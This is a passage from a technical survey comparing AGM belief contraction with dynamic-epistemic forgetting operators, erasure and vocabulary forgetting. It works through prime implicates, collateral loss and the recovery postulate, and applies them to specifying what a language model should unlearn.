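*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández-Duque, Nepomuceno-Fernández and colleagues, 2018; first appeared in 2015) gives a construction for forgetting any propositional formula. They decided against the AGM solution, which lets in the nearest worlds where the target is false, because they were modelling knowledge. Someone who merely believes that her door is locked still considers it possible, though less plausible, that the door is open, so ranking the possibilities she doesn't believe in makes sense. Someone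 who knows that the door is locked has discarded the worlds where it is open, and Fernández-Duque and colleagues see no natural ordering among worlds that an agent knows not to be actual.

The argument is persuasive about what an idealised knower has in her head, but someone else can still rank the discarded worlds. A developer who would rather remove *p* than *q* has such a ranking, based on danger or usefulness rather than plausibility. The argument does establish that the agent's knowledge alone doesn't determine how to forget the target. If nobody provides a ranking, the options have to come from the target's logical form.

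### Prime implicates and copies

A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is a disjunction of literals. A prime implicate of a formula π is a clause that follows from π but would no longer follow if we removed any of its literals. Every formula has finitely many prime implicates, and their conjunction is equivalent to the formula.

| π | Prime implicates of π | Prime implicates of ¬π |
|---|---|---|
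| *p* ∧ *q* | *p*; *q* | ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* |
| *p* ∨ *q* | *p* ∨ *q* | ¬*p*; ¬*q* |
| *p* → *q* | ¬*p* ∨ *q* | *p*; ¬*q* |
| *p* ↔ *q* | ¬*p* ∨ *q*; *p* ∨ ¬*q* | *p* ∨ *q*; ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* |

Making any one of π's prime implicates false makes π false. Allowing several to be falsified at once would give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for *n* prime implicates. Fernández-Duque and colleagues rule this out, partly because there are so many combinations and partly because some are impossible. For example, no world falsifies both ¬*p* ∨ *q* and *p* ∨ ¬*q*, because the first is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, and the second only when *p* is false and *q* is true.

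Prime implicates also make the wording of the target irrelevant, since logically equivalent formulas have the same prime implicates. For example, *p* ∧ (*p* ∨ *q*) is equivalent to *p*. If Anna worked from the clauses as written, she might pick *p* ∨ *q* and lose *q* unnecessarily. This can't happen with prime implicates, because the formula's only one is *p*.

Forgetting whether π then goes as follows:

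1. Choose one prime implicate of π and one of ¬π. Call them *D*₁ and *D*₂.
2. Keep all the original worlds as they were.
3. Add a copy of every world. Throughout this copy, make each literal in *D*₁ false and leave all other atoms alone.
4. Add another copy and do the same with *D*₂.
5. If the agent considered world *v* possible from world *w*, she now considers every version of *v* possible from every version of *w*.

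The facts don't change, because the actual world is still the original version. But the worlds the agent considers possible now include some where π is false (from the copy for *D*₁) and some where it is true (from the copy for *D*₂).

Fernández-Duque and colleagues write [‡π]φ for "after the agent forgets whether π, φ holds", which is true only if φ holds for every choice of *D*₁ and *D*₂. The dual, ⟨‡π⟩φ, requires only that φ hold for some choice. If π has *m* prime implicates and ¬π has *n*, the operator covers all *m* × *n* choices without selecting one. To promise that Anna will still know *q*, a developer would need [‡π]φ to be true, where φ is "Anna knows *q*", but often only ⟨‡π⟩φ is true.

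Each choice is minimal in the sense that, according to a footnote, it changes the agent's knowledge as little as possible. Copying every world does add more worlds than necessary, and whether the change in knowledge is minimal depends on how one measures knowledge. Suppose Anna knows that the key is in the blue box (*p*) but doesn't know whether it is raining (*t*). The construction adds two worlds where *p* is false, a wet one and a dry one. An AGM remainder would add only one, perhaps the wet one, and Anna would still know *p* ∨ *t*, which she no longer knows after the copying. She would lose fewer sentences, but she would also believe that if the key isn't in the blue box, it must be raining. Copying every world prevents such accidental connections, because *t* varies in the new worlds exactly as it did in the old ones.

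### "And", "or" and "if"

Anna starts by knowing *p* and *q*, so she considers only 11 possible. The table applies the construction to three targets.

| Forget whether | Clause of π made false | Clause of ¬π made false | Worlds she then considers possible | Strongest thing she still knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* ∧ *q* | *p* | ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* | 11, 01 | *q* |
| *p* ∧ *q* | *q* | ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* | 11, 10 | *p* |
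| *p* ∨ *q* | *p* ∨ *q* | ¬*p* or ¬*q* | 11, 00 | *p* ↔ *q* |
| *p* → *q* | ¬*p* ∨ *q* | *p* | 11, 10, 01 | *p* ∨ *q* |
| *p* → *q* | ¬*p* ∨ *q* | ¬*q* | 11, 10 | *p* |

Forgetting the conjunction has two possible outcomes, and in each Anna keeps one of her two facts. Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove this for any agent who knew *p* ∧ *q*. The logic does not determine which fact she keeps. The third AGM remainder, where she knows only that *p* and *q* are both true or both false, is no longer a possible outcome. The difference from AGM is large with ten known atoms, since forgetting their conjunction has ten outcomes, each of which preserves nine atoms.

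That improvement depends on our choice of atoms. Suppose we had described the same situation with *p* and, instead of *q*, an atom *e* that stands for "*p* and *q* are both true or both false". Anna's knowledge would then be *p* ∧ *e*. Making only *p* false gives the old world 00, and making only *e* false gives 10. The poor outcome has replaced the one where she remembers only *q*. Nobody would describe a key and a cellar in terms of *e*, but there is no agreed list of atoms for the contents of a language model, so a specification of this kind would depend on the list its author chose.

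To forget whether *p* ∨ *q*, Anna must forget both atoms. The disjunction's only prime implicate is itself, and to make it false in one copy she must make both *p* and *q* false. The choice between ¬*p* and ¬*q* for the other copy makes no difference, because both atoms were already true. She still knows that *p* ↔ *q*, so a single hint would restore both facts.

The conditional can be false in only one way, but its negation has two prime implicates. In the example that Fernández-Duque and colleagues use, the agent considers two worlds possible, the actual one where *p* and *q* are true and another where *p* is false, and in the second world she would not consider the first possible. Whichever clause of the negation she falsifies, she ends up with the same knowledge of plain facts, but the two outcomes differ in what she thinks about her own knowledge. In one outcome but not the other, she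 considers it possible that *p* is false and *q* is true while she still thinks *p* and *q* might both be true.

For Anna, who knew both atoms, the same choice does affect which facts she still knows. She loses *q* either way. If she falsifies *p* in the copy for ¬π, she also loses *p*. That second loss is unnecessary, because the copy is there to supply worlds where *p* → *q* is true, and she already had one.

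### Forgetting that π, and forgetting whether π

Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove the main guarantee, that after forgetting whether π holds, the agent knows neither π nor ¬π, whatever the choice of clauses. The proof assumes that π is neither a tautology nor a contradiction and that the agent's knowledge is consistent. A consistent agent considers at least one world possible. After forgetting, she considers possible a version of that world in which a prime implicate of π is false, which makes π false, and another in which a prime implicate of ¬π is false, which makes π true.

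An agent with inconsistent knowledge considers no world possible, so there are no worlds to copy, and she trivially "knows" everything both before and after forgetting. A tautology has no prime implicates, so there is no way to choose *D*₁ and the operator has no outcome. Every statement of the form [‡π]φ is therefore vacuously true when π is a tautology, even if φ is absurd. AGM contraction by a tautology leaves the belief set unchanged, which is easier to work with in a specification.

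A simpler operator, written †, omits the copy for ¬π. Fernández-Duque and colleagues call this forgetting π, rather than forgetting whether π. They consider it closer to belief contraction, and it even satisfies a restricted form of recovery. It seems the better choice for unlearning whenever the developer knows that the model holds the target to be true. The original worlds already make the target true, so adding worlds where it is false is enough to leave the agent undecided. This avoids the needless losses that the other copy can cause. Suppose Anna knows that *p* is true and *q* is false. If she forgets *p* ∨ *q*, she adds the world 00, where both are false, and still knows that *q* is false. If she forgets whether *p* ∨ *q*, she may also add 11, where both are true, and so no longer know that *q* is false.

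Forgetting whether π is not equivalent to forgetting π and then forgetting ¬π. For a counterexample, suppose the agent knows that *p* and *q* are both false, and let π be "at least one of them is false".

- In two steps, she first falsifies π, which adds the world 11. When she then forgets ¬π, she may do so by making *q* false throughout a new copy. The copy of 11 becomes 10.
- In one step, both copies start from the original world 00. One becomes 11, and the other stays 00 whichever clause she picks. The world 10 never appears.

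She therefore still knows that *p* and *q* have the same truth value after forgetting in one step, but she can lose that knowledge too if she forgets in two. This happens because the second round of forgetting operates on worlds that the first round created. Like Chandler and Booth's finding that order matters when an agent contracts by several beliefs in turn, this result is a reason to be wary of dividing one removal into a series.

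### Forgetting what one never knew

Neither operator requires the agent to know the target. Suppose that she considers only the world 10 possible, so that she knows *p* and knows that *q* is false. She doesn't know *p* ∧ *q*. If someone tells her to forget it anyway, she may come to consider 00 possible too, where *p* is false, and so no longer know where the key is. Fernández-Duque and colleagues say of a similar case that the agent acquires "new reasons" not to know the formula.

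They repair this with a conditional version of †. If the agent knows π, she forgets it as before. Otherwise nothing changes, so the AGM vacuity postulate holds. The conditional operator adds no expressive power, because one can define it from the unconditional operator and a statement that the agent knows π. A conditional version of forgetting whether π would need three cases: the agent knows π, she knows ¬π, or she knows neither.

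*Confess What You Know* traced similar damage in language models to overly broad forget sets. The mechanism in a neural network is surely different, but the conditional operator suggests testing for the knowledge before trying to remove it, and that precaution would apply there too.

### Strong and dependent forgetting

The operators so far allow several outcomes. Strong forgetting allows only one, because it adds a copy for every prime implicate of π and of ¬π at once. For *p* ∧ *q*, the new copies contribute 01, 10 and 11, so Anna no longer knows *p* or *q*, though she still knows that at least one of them is true. Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove that every consistent agent loses both conjuncts in this way.

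Strong forgetting thus meets the stricter policy on the dangerous recipe, under which the agent should know neither ingredient, and Anna can infer nothing about *q* if she later learns *p*. But where a policy against knowing the whole recipe would have been enough, strong forgetting removes more knowledge than necessary. An agent that knows ten atoms and strongly forgets their conjunction loses all ten, as it did under contraction with Dalal's distance ordering.

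Dependent forgetting lets Anna falsify a different clause in each world of a copy, whereas uniform forgetting makes her falsify the same clause in all of them. If she again doesn't know whether it is raining, she might make *p* false in the wet world and *q* false in the dry one. She then considers both worlds possible, so she knows neither *p* nor *q*, whereas uniform forgetting would always have left her knowing one of them. Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove that the two versions obey different logics, even when the possible worlds satisfy the usual conditions for knowledge. They suggest that losing more information may suit some applications. Oddly, how much Anna may lose under dependent forgetting depends on how many unrelated things she was unsure about, because every additional world gives her another chance to vary the clause. When there is only one world, as in the table above,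 the two versions agree.

### Axioms and the number of cases

Dynamic epistemic logicians represent many events with action models. An action model lists the possible actions, when each can happen, which facts each changes, and which actions the agent can't tell apart. The model for forgetting whether *p* ∧ *q*, with *p* as the chosen clause, has three actions. One changes nothing, one makes *p* false, and one makes *p* and *q* both true. Each can happen in any world, and Anna can't tell which has happened, as if someone might have moved the key while she was out of the room. Combining this action model with Anna's original worlds produces exactly the copies described above.

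This equivalence gave Fernández-Duque and colleagues their main result, a sound and complete set of axioms for uniform forgetting whether. The axioms work by rewriting a statement about what holds after forgetting as a statement about what holds before:

- A statement about forgetting whether π becomes a conjunction with one part for each pair of clauses.
- Under an action that changes an atom, the atom becomes "true" or "false". Under an action that doesn't, it stays as it is.
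- Negations and conjunctions carry over unchanged.
- "The agent knows φ afterwards" becomes "the agent knows beforehand that φ would hold after each of the three actions".

We can use these axioms to check the first row of the table. The three actions turn *q* into *q*, *q* and "true", so Anna knows *q* afterwards if she knows it now, which she does. They turn *p* into *p*, "false" and "true", so she would know *p* afterwards only if she knew "false" now, which a consistent agent never does. Repeating these steps removes every forgetting operator from a formula, so standard epistemic logic can then answer any question about forgetting. The axioms don't cover dependent forgetting, which Fernández-Duque and colleagues didn't axiomatize because it doesn't fit action models in any straightforward way.

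The first axiom can require a lot of computation, because the number of clause pairs can grow exponentially with the length of π. Suppose that a dangerous result follows from *a*₁ and *b*₁ together, or from *a*₂ and *b*₂ together, and so on for ten routes, and that the agent has to forget that any route is complete. Each prime implicate of this target contains one statement from each route, so there are 1,024 of them. Pairing these with the ten prime implicates of the negation gives 10,240 cases. Strong forgetting replaces the many cases with one model that may be exponentially larger.

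Each of those clauses corresponds to a sensible way of forgetting, which removes one statement from every route, much as Hansson's incision function removes a sentence from every kernel. The list of clauses is shorter when routes share a statement. In the earlier example where Anna also believed that the key is always in the same room as the blue box (*s*), her target was in effect (*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (*s* ∧ *q*). This has two prime implicates, *q* and *p* ∨ *s*, so she can forget either *q* alone or both *p* and *s*. The construction finds these options automatically, provided that someone has written all the routes into the target.

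Fernández-Duque and colleagues defined their operators only for propositional targets, so an agent can't use them to forget what somebody else knows or what she knows about her own knowledge. They list extending the operators to these cases as future work.

### Contraction on ordinary models of belief

A decade after the paper first appeared, van Ditmarsch and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a general mechanism for belief contraction in dynamic epistemic logic, and that this operator came closest. They introduced a logic that quantifies over all the ways agents could be less informed than they are. It can express that some loss of information would make Anna ignorant of *p*. But the quantifier covers every possible loss, including those that leave nobody knowing any facts. Their results are for arbitrary accessibility relations, and they leave the special case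 of knowledge for later work.

Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, define contraction by a particular target. They first describe a limitation of plausibility orderings. Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob tells her that it might be open. She ought to suspend judgement, which means ranking the open-door world and the closed-door world as equally plausible. The standard way to update such an ordering combines it with an ordering of events, giving priority to the more plausible event and using the old ranking only to break ties. They prove that no such update leaves Alice undecided, because it would have to contain an endless chain of ever more plausible worlds, which the definition of a plausibility ordering forbids.

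This result applies to only one method of updating. Grove's contraction, which adds the nearest worlds where the target is false, does leave Alice undecided. Belardinelli and Zhang's other, more general objection is that plausibility models imply that anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it, but people can be wrong about their own beliefs. They give the example of an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently hires from one gender.

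They therefore work without an ordering. A model may contain worlds that the agent doesn't consider possible, and contraction draws on those:

- If the agent believes φ, she adds every world in the model where φ is false to the worlds she considers possible.
- If she doesn't believe φ, nothing changes for her.

The condition serves the same purpose as in conditional forgetting. Without it, an agent who already doubted φ would have to consider more worlds possible and lose beliefs that the announcement gave her no reason to doubt.

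The operation adds no new worlds to the model, so its effect depends heavily on which worlds the model already contains. Suppose Anna believes *p* ∧ *q* and the model includes all four combinations of the two atoms. Contracting by the conjunction adds 10, 01 and 00 to the worlds she considers possible, so she now believes only tautologies. This is full meet contraction, the extreme case that AGM theorists usually want to avoid. If the model contains only 11 and 10, she keeps *p*. Whoever builds the model is therefore making the choice that an AGM theorist would express with an ordering, but less visibly.

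Belardinelli and Zhang then check the AGM postulates, translated into statements about what the agent believes after contraction. Closure and extensionality always hold. Success, inclusion, vacuity, recovery and both conjunctive postulates do not hold in general. Most of these failures concern beliefs about beliefs. For example, after Bob's remark, Alice comes to believe that she doesn't believe the door is closed. Contraction has added a belief, which inclusion forbids.

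The results are much better for plain facts. Success holds for every propositional target if the model contains a world where the target is false. Inclusion and conjunctive overlap hold for the propositional beliefs that survive, and conjunctive inclusion does too if the relevant conjunct is propositional. Vacuity holds under the stricter condition that no agent believes the target at any world in the model. The claim that this kind of contraction violates many AGM postulates is therefore correct, but it need not concern a developer whose target and retain set contain only ordinary facts. It would matter to a developer who also cared what the agent believes about her own ignorance. A more general version of the logic covers private announcements, so Alice can start to doubt whether the door is closed while a distracted colleague still believes that it is closed and that Alice is sure of it.

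### Forgetting as a loss of skill

Liang and Wáng (2024), in *Epistemic Skills*, keep the possible worlds fixed and change the agent's ability to distinguish them. They label each pair of worlds with the set of skills that don help tell the two apart. An agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that her skills can't distinguish from the actual one. She learns by gaining skills and forgets by losing them, and a proposition is forgettable if she could lose some skills and as a result no longer know it.

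An extended version, *Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2025), has an example in which Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn look beautiful and the other four planets don't. Observers may be able to detect a planet's size, its distance from the sun, or whether it has a moon. An observer of Earth who can detect size and moons knows that the planet looks beautiful, because the only other small planet with a moon is Mars. An observer who can detect distance and moons knows it too, but one who can detect only size and distance doesn't, because she can't rule out Mercury or Venus.

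An observer with all three skills could therefore lose either the skill for size or the one for distance and still know that the planet looks beautiful. If she lost the ability to detect moons, she would forget that it does. This is the problem of several routes again, with skills in place of premises. A developer who removed the wrong skill would do some damage to the model without removing the target knowledge.

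A single skill can also support more than one piece of knowledge. In a five-world example from the 2024 paper, an agent with three skills knows that *p*₃ is true and *p*₂ is false. Losing any one skill doesn't make her forget *p*₃. Liang and Wáng show that losing a particular pair does, and one can check in their model that the same loss also makes her forget that *p*₂ is false, though she keeps her knowledge of *p*₁. No choice of clause could have prevented her from forgetting about *p*₂, because this follows from what the two skills enabled her to know.

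Computing the effect of a stated loss of skills doesn't require quantifiers over skill sets, and model checking takes polynomial time in the versions of the logic without them. Asking whether something can be forgotten at all does require these quantifiers, and Liang and Wáng prove that model checking is then PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

This logic looks promising for unlearning because it represents skills, which hazardous capabilities often include alongside facts, but its notion of skill is unusual. Liang and Wáng count anything that helps an agent know more, such as having access to the files on the Kennedy assassination. In their model, a skill only lets an agent distinguish between possible worlds. The logic can therefore represent an agent who can no longer recognise a contaminated sample, but not one who still recognises it and can no longer purify it.

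## The two theories compared on collateral loss

AGM contraction and the forgetting operators of dynamic epistemic logic both make an agent consider more worlds possible, so we can apply them to the same cases and compare what the agent loses under each. Fernández-Duque and colleagues left a full comparison for future work, but much of it follows from the definitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent performs a partial meet contraction by adding one or more worlds where the target is false to the worlds she considers possible. The simpler forgetting operator, †, does the same if she knows the target, since it copies her worlds and makes one of the target's prime implicates false in every copy. The six basic AGM postulates therefore allow whatever † does to her knowledge of plain facts. AGM also allows many outcomes that † excludes, so the question is whether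 † excludes the right ones.

### Giving up one fact out of ten

When an agent who knows ten atoms gives up their conjunction, each of the ten possible outcomes of † preserves nine of the atoms. AGM allows 1,023 remainders, and one chosen at random preserves just under five atoms on average. Full meet contraction preserves none, because it adds every world where the conjunction is false.

The operator doesn't always keep losses this small. Suppose Anna knows *a*, *b* and *c* and has to forget (*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (¬*b* ∨ *c*). The target's prime implicates are its two clauses and *a* ∨ *c*, which follows from them. She loses only *c* if she falsifies ¬*b* ∨ *c*, but two atoms if she falsifies either of the others. The operator allows all three outcomes without ranking them, whereas an AGM agent who used Dalal's distance would choose to lose only *c*.

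Falsifying *a* ∨ *c* also violates conjunctive overlap, one of the supplementary AGM postulates. If Anna gave up only *a* ∨ *b*, she would still know *c*, and if she gave up only ¬*b* ∨ *c*, she would still know *a*. In both cases she would still know *a* ∨ *c*, so the postulate requires her to keep that belief when she gives up the conjunction of the two. The operator is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the basic postulates if she knew the target, but not the supplementary ones.

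### Losing an unrelated fact

Now suppose Anna knows only that the key is in the blue box (*p*) and that the box is in the cellar (*q*), and she has to give up *p*. Full meet contraction adds both worlds where *p* is false, so she considers 11, 01 and 00 possible. She is left with only *p* → *q*, so she has also forgotten where the box is. Yet this contraction satisfies all eight postulates, because treating every remainder as equally good is a transitive preference. The operator † adds only 01, so she still knows *q*.

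A more selective contraction can do worse. In an example from The Informational Turn's blog post *Respecting Relevance in Belief Change*, the agent adds only 00 and so keeps *p* ↔ *q*. If she later learns that *p* is false, she concludes that *q* is false too. Anna would go from knowing that the box is in the cellar to being sure that it isn't, because of news about the key.

Parikh's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (1999) proposed a condition to prevent this. If an agent's beliefs divide into two parts that share no atoms, and the change concerns only the atoms of one part, then everything in the other part should survive. Parikh stated the condition for revision, but it carries over to contraction: if *K* = Cn(*A* ∪ *B*), where *A* and *B* share no atoms, and the target φ uses only atoms from *A*, then *B* ⊆ *K* ÷ φ.

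Parikh also proved that any finite set of formulas has a finest division of this kind. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extends the proof to infinite sets and shows how to modify AGM operations to meet the condition. Contraction with Dalal's distance meets it without modification, because changing an atom outside the target's part only makes a world more distant. However, *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) finds that the condition conflicts with Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's influential approach to repeated belief revision. A developer who receives one removal request after another might run into a similar conflict.

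The operator † gives a stronger guarantee than Parikh's condition. It changes only the atoms in the chosen clause, so the agent keeps every belief about plain facts that doesn't mention those atoms, even if its beliefs can't be divided into parts that share no atoms.

### Losing the rule

This guarantee has a bad consequence when the target follows from other beliefs. Suppose Anna also knows the rule (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*, and therefore knows that the key is in the cellar (*r*). If she forgets *r* with †, the only clause she can falsify is *r*, so she adds the world where *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false. She still believes *p* and *q* but gives up the rule, which is the most useful of the three beliefs.

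Parikh's condition requires the same loss. Makinson explains in *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing* that relevance in this sense is relative to a particular belief set, divided as finely as possible. Anna's belief set is Cn({*p*, *q*, *r*}), since the rule follows from *r*, and it contains no record of why she believes *r*. The set divides into three single atoms, so *p* and *q* count as irrelevant to *r* and must be kept, which leaves only the rule to give up.

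Anna can keep the rule if we treat it as a law that holds in every possible world. AGM permits this because its theorems hold for any consequence relation that meets a few general conditions, including one that makes the rule a tautology. Three minimal outcomes then remain. She gives up only *p*, only *q*, or both while still believing that they are either both true or both false.

The operator can reach these outcomes only if someone rewrites the target. Forgetting *p* ∨ *r* makes both atoms false in the copy, so Anna loses *p* and *r* but keeps *q* and the rule. Forgetting *q* ∨ *r* or *p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r* gives the other two outcomes. Whoever writes the target must first decide which premises Anna will lose. Anna also can't relearn the rule after forgetting *r* without knowing *r* again, because she then discards the only world where *r* was false.

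### When protected beliefs imply the target

A developer might want to protect all three of Anna's starting beliefs, but neither theory can do this. Let *P* be the set of protected beliefs and φ the target, which is not a tautology. If *P* implies φ and all of *P* survives the contraction, then φ is in the result by closure, which violates the success postulate. So when the protected beliefs imply the target, no contraction can remove the target and keep them all.

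The possible-worlds version doesn't depend on any of the AGM postulates. If an agent knows everything in *P*, all of *P* is true in every world she considers possible. The target is also true in those worlds, so she knows it too. This applies to †, strong forgetting and any future operator.

The converse also holds. If *P* doesn't imply φ, some world makes all of *P* true and φ false. An agent who believes φ can add that world to those she considers possible. She then gives up φ, keeps *P* and satisfies the basic postulates. If she must stop believing each of several targets, a suitable contraction exists exactly when *P* implies none of them.

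David Makinson's screened revision includes a similar check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who uses it accepts new information only if it is consistent with her core beliefs. The counterpart for forgetting would be to refuse a request whenever the protected beliefs imply the target. If a developer could write the forget and retain sets as formulas, software could run this check before training.

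Protecting beliefs less strictly helps only a little. Suppose Anna's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and the developer wants her to stay at least 99% sure of *p*, of *q* and of the rule. Since *r* can be false only if at least one of the three is, she must be at least 97% sure of *r*. Her confidence in *r* can fall to 50% only if her doubts about the three add up to at least 50 percentage points. If the target depended on ten premises instead of three, five points of doubt about each could be enough.

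The proof assumes that the agent draws the conclusions that follow from her beliefs. If Anna never combined *p*, *q* and the rule, she could keep all three without knowing *r*. But that would protect the secret only until someone asked her to think it through.

### How the choice of atoms changes the result

Parikh's condition, like †, depends on which statements count as atoms. Suppose an office has two meeting rooms, one large and one small. Let *p* be "Monday's meeting is in the large room" and *q* be "Tuesday's meeting is in the large room". One assistant writes down *p* and *q*. Another writes down *p* and *e*, where *e* is "Tuesday's meeting is in the same room as Monday's". They know the same things, because *q* follows from *p* and *e*, and *e* follows from *p* and *q*.

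Both assistants now have to forget where Monday's meeting is. With *p* and *q* as the atoms, Parikh's condition protects *q*, so the first assistant still knows where to go on Tuesday. With *p* and *e* as the atoms, it protects *e*, so the second assistant still knows that the two meetings are in the same room but not which room. This second result is the outcome from the blog post. The condition requires it when the atoms are *p* and *e* but forbids it when they are *p* and *q*. No assistant can forget *p* and meet the condition under both choices of atoms, because *q* and *e* together imply *p*.

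The AGM postulates don't have this problem, since they depend only on logical consequence and apply equally to both descriptions. But for the same reason, they cannot exclude either outcome. Any more selective theory needs a basis for preferring one outcome, whether an ordering of worlds or a list of atoms. An ordering makes the preference explicit, whereas people can easily mistake a list of atoms for a neutral description.

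### Forgetting a word instead of a belief

In 1994, Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter used "forgetting" in a different sense, defining what it means to forget a whole relation, such as "is a student". Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, extended this idea to any logic with a consequence relation. Under his definition, an agent who forgets a set of symbols keeps exactly those consequences of her beliefs that don't contain those symbols.

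Nayak, Chen and Lin, in *Forgetting and Update*, illustrate the difference with the nursery rhyme about Cock Robin. Giving up a belief determines what to believe if one can no longer maintain that the cook killed Cock Robin, while forgetting in Delgrande's sense determines what to believe if one's language has no concept of killing.

Vocabulary removal always has a single result, and forgetting two symbols together gives the same result as forgetting them one after the other, in either order. Contraction has neither property, so vocabulary removal would be easier to use as a specification.

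But forgetting a symbol removes the wrong things for our purposes. If Anna forgets the symbol *r*, she keeps *p* and *q* and loses the rule, as she did with †. If she forgets *p*, she still knows *r*, because *r* followed from what she knew and doesn't mention *p*. Forgetting a premise's symbols therefore never removes a conclusion that can be stated without them. Synonyms can also preserve what she was meant to forget. If she knows that *r* is equivalent to another atom *s*, "the key is on the lowest floor", and forgets only *r*, she still believes *s*.

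The collateral loss can also be very large. In Delgrande's example, someone believes that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers, but because of climate change the birds now arrive when the blackcurrants flower. If she updated her belief by first forgetting the words in the old one, she would lose everything she knew about hummingbirds, including their size and colouring. Similarly, a developer who removed the name of a pathogen from a model's vocabulary would also remove what the model knows about vaccines against it.

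Delgrande also explains why the definition can't remove a single fact such as "John is a student". If we remove only the sentences that contain this fact, the agent still believes that someone who is John is a student, so the fact still follows. To fix this, we would have to find the largest belief sets that don't imply the fact and then choose among them, which is AGM contraction. Delgrande concludes that contraction is usually the right operation for removing facts.

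Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting in Action*, also found vocabulary removal more drastic than necessary. They model an agent that forgets what it learned from a particular observation. Their robot downloads the code for a door, opens the door and then forgets the result of the download, so it again considers both codes possible. No one has to supply an ordering, because the agent's history determines which worlds return. However, if the robot had learned the code from two separate observations, forgetting one would not remove the code. Similarly, unlearning the influence of particular data does not remove a fact that other documents also contain.

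### Erasure, one world at a time

Contraction suits an agent who changes her mind about a world that stays the same. If the world itself may have changed, logicians use erasure instead. In an example from *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*, by Creignou, Ktari and Papini, an agent believes that exactly one of two objects, A or B, is on a table. She doesn't believe that B is on the table, so contracting by that claim changes nothing.

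Suppose someone has sent a robot to make sure that B is not on the table. The agent considers each of her two worlds in turn. If A was on the table, nothing has changed. If B was on the table, the robot has removed B and the table is empty. She therefore adds the world with the empty table and no longer believes that at least one object is on the table.

For each world that the agent considers possible, erasure adds the nearest worlds where the target is false. Contraction adds the worlds where the target is false that are nearest to her beliefs as a whole. The two operations agree when she considers only one world possible and both measure distance from it in the same way, so erasure gives the same results as contraction in the cases where Anna knows every atom.

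The operator † also works one world at a time. For a single atom, it gives the same result as erasure with Dalal's distance, which explains why both can make an agent lose something she knew even when she never knew the target. Forgetting whether an atom is true, which uses two copies, corresponds to a theorem of Nayak and colleagues, who proved that forgetting an atom leaves exactly what would survive both erasing it and erasing its negation. So the dynamic-epistemic operator, erasure and vocabulary removal are very closely related for single atoms, but differ for compound targets. For example, if Anna knows *p* and *q* and erases *p* ∧ *q*, the worlds 01 and 10 are equally near, so she adds both and loses both facts, whereas with † she would have lost only one.

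Unlearning looks more like contraction in this respect, since a developer who wants a model to forget something isn't reporting a change in the world. But erasure treats each world separately, so it avoids the accidental connections that contraction can create, such as one between the weather and the key. The conditional version of † shares this advantage and, like contraction, changes nothing if the agent doesn't know the target.

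### The dispute over recovery

The recovery postulate, under which adding a belief back restores everything lost with it, fits some everyday cases. Someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, does seem to return to where she started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes three cases in which recovery seems wrong:

- A woman reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she no longer believes that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then says that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, the woman again believes in both the son and the daughter.
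- A man believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. He gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and the belief about murder goes with it. When he later learns that George is a shoplifter, it follows that George is a criminal, so recovery makes him believe again that George is a mass murderer.
- In an example from Isaac Levi, someone believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads. She wants to consider whether it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so she removes the belief that there was a toss and then supposes that there was one. Recovery immediately gives her "heads" as well.

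All three cases arise because Recovery requires that an agent who gives up φ keep φ → ψ for every other belief ψ she loses. The woman who read the novel still believes that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son, although her only reason to believe this was a book she no longer trusts.

A defender of recovery can reply that the woman contracted by too little, because the friend's remark discredited the whole book and she should have given up those conditionals too. This seems right, but she would then need to know which beliefs came from the book, and a belief set doesn't contain that information.

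Replacing the recovery postulate has proved difficult. Core-retainment requires only that every lost belief contributed in some way to the target, but for belief sets it implies recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids recovery. The agent keeps only the beliefs that are more entrenched than the target, so for any two beliefs, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she cannot give up at least one of these beliefs without losing the other. The Encyclopedia considers this highly implausible and calls the search for a better operation on belief sets an open problem.

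Belief bases avoid this problem. If the base lists "the coin was tossed" and "it landed heads" separately, contracting by the first removes both, because the second implies the first. Adding the first back doesn't restore the second. Hansson's relevance postulate, which is different from Parikh's condition, still prevents needless losses. An agent may remove a belief only if some set of her original beliefs, including everything she kept, doesn't imply the target but would if the removed belief were added.

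Fernández-Duque and colleagues proved a restricted form of recovery for †. If an agent knows π and some statement φ is true, then φ is true again after she forgets π and hears a truthful public announcement of π. The statement may concern plain facts or what she knows, including what she knows about her own knowledge. Forgetting adds only worlds where π is false, and the announcement removes them all, leaving her original worlds. This works whichever clause she falsified. She must have known π at the start, because otherwise the announcement would also remove some of her original worlds. The proof assumes that her knowledge is transitive, meaning that any world she could consider possible from one of her possible worlds is already among them.

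Forgetting whether π doesn't have this property. If Anna knows *p* and *q* and forgets whether *p* → *q*, she may end up considering 11, 10 and 01 possible. Hearing that *p* → *q* is true removes 10 but leaves 01, the extra copy that made her lose *p* unnecessarily, so she still doesn't know *p*.

### Reminders and hazardous knowledge

Recovery suits an honest agent who gave up a belief because of a doubt that proved unfounded, since she wants her old beliefs back without gathering all the evidence again. With hazardous knowledge, the person who supplies the reminder may be the same person the developer wants to stop from learning the rest.

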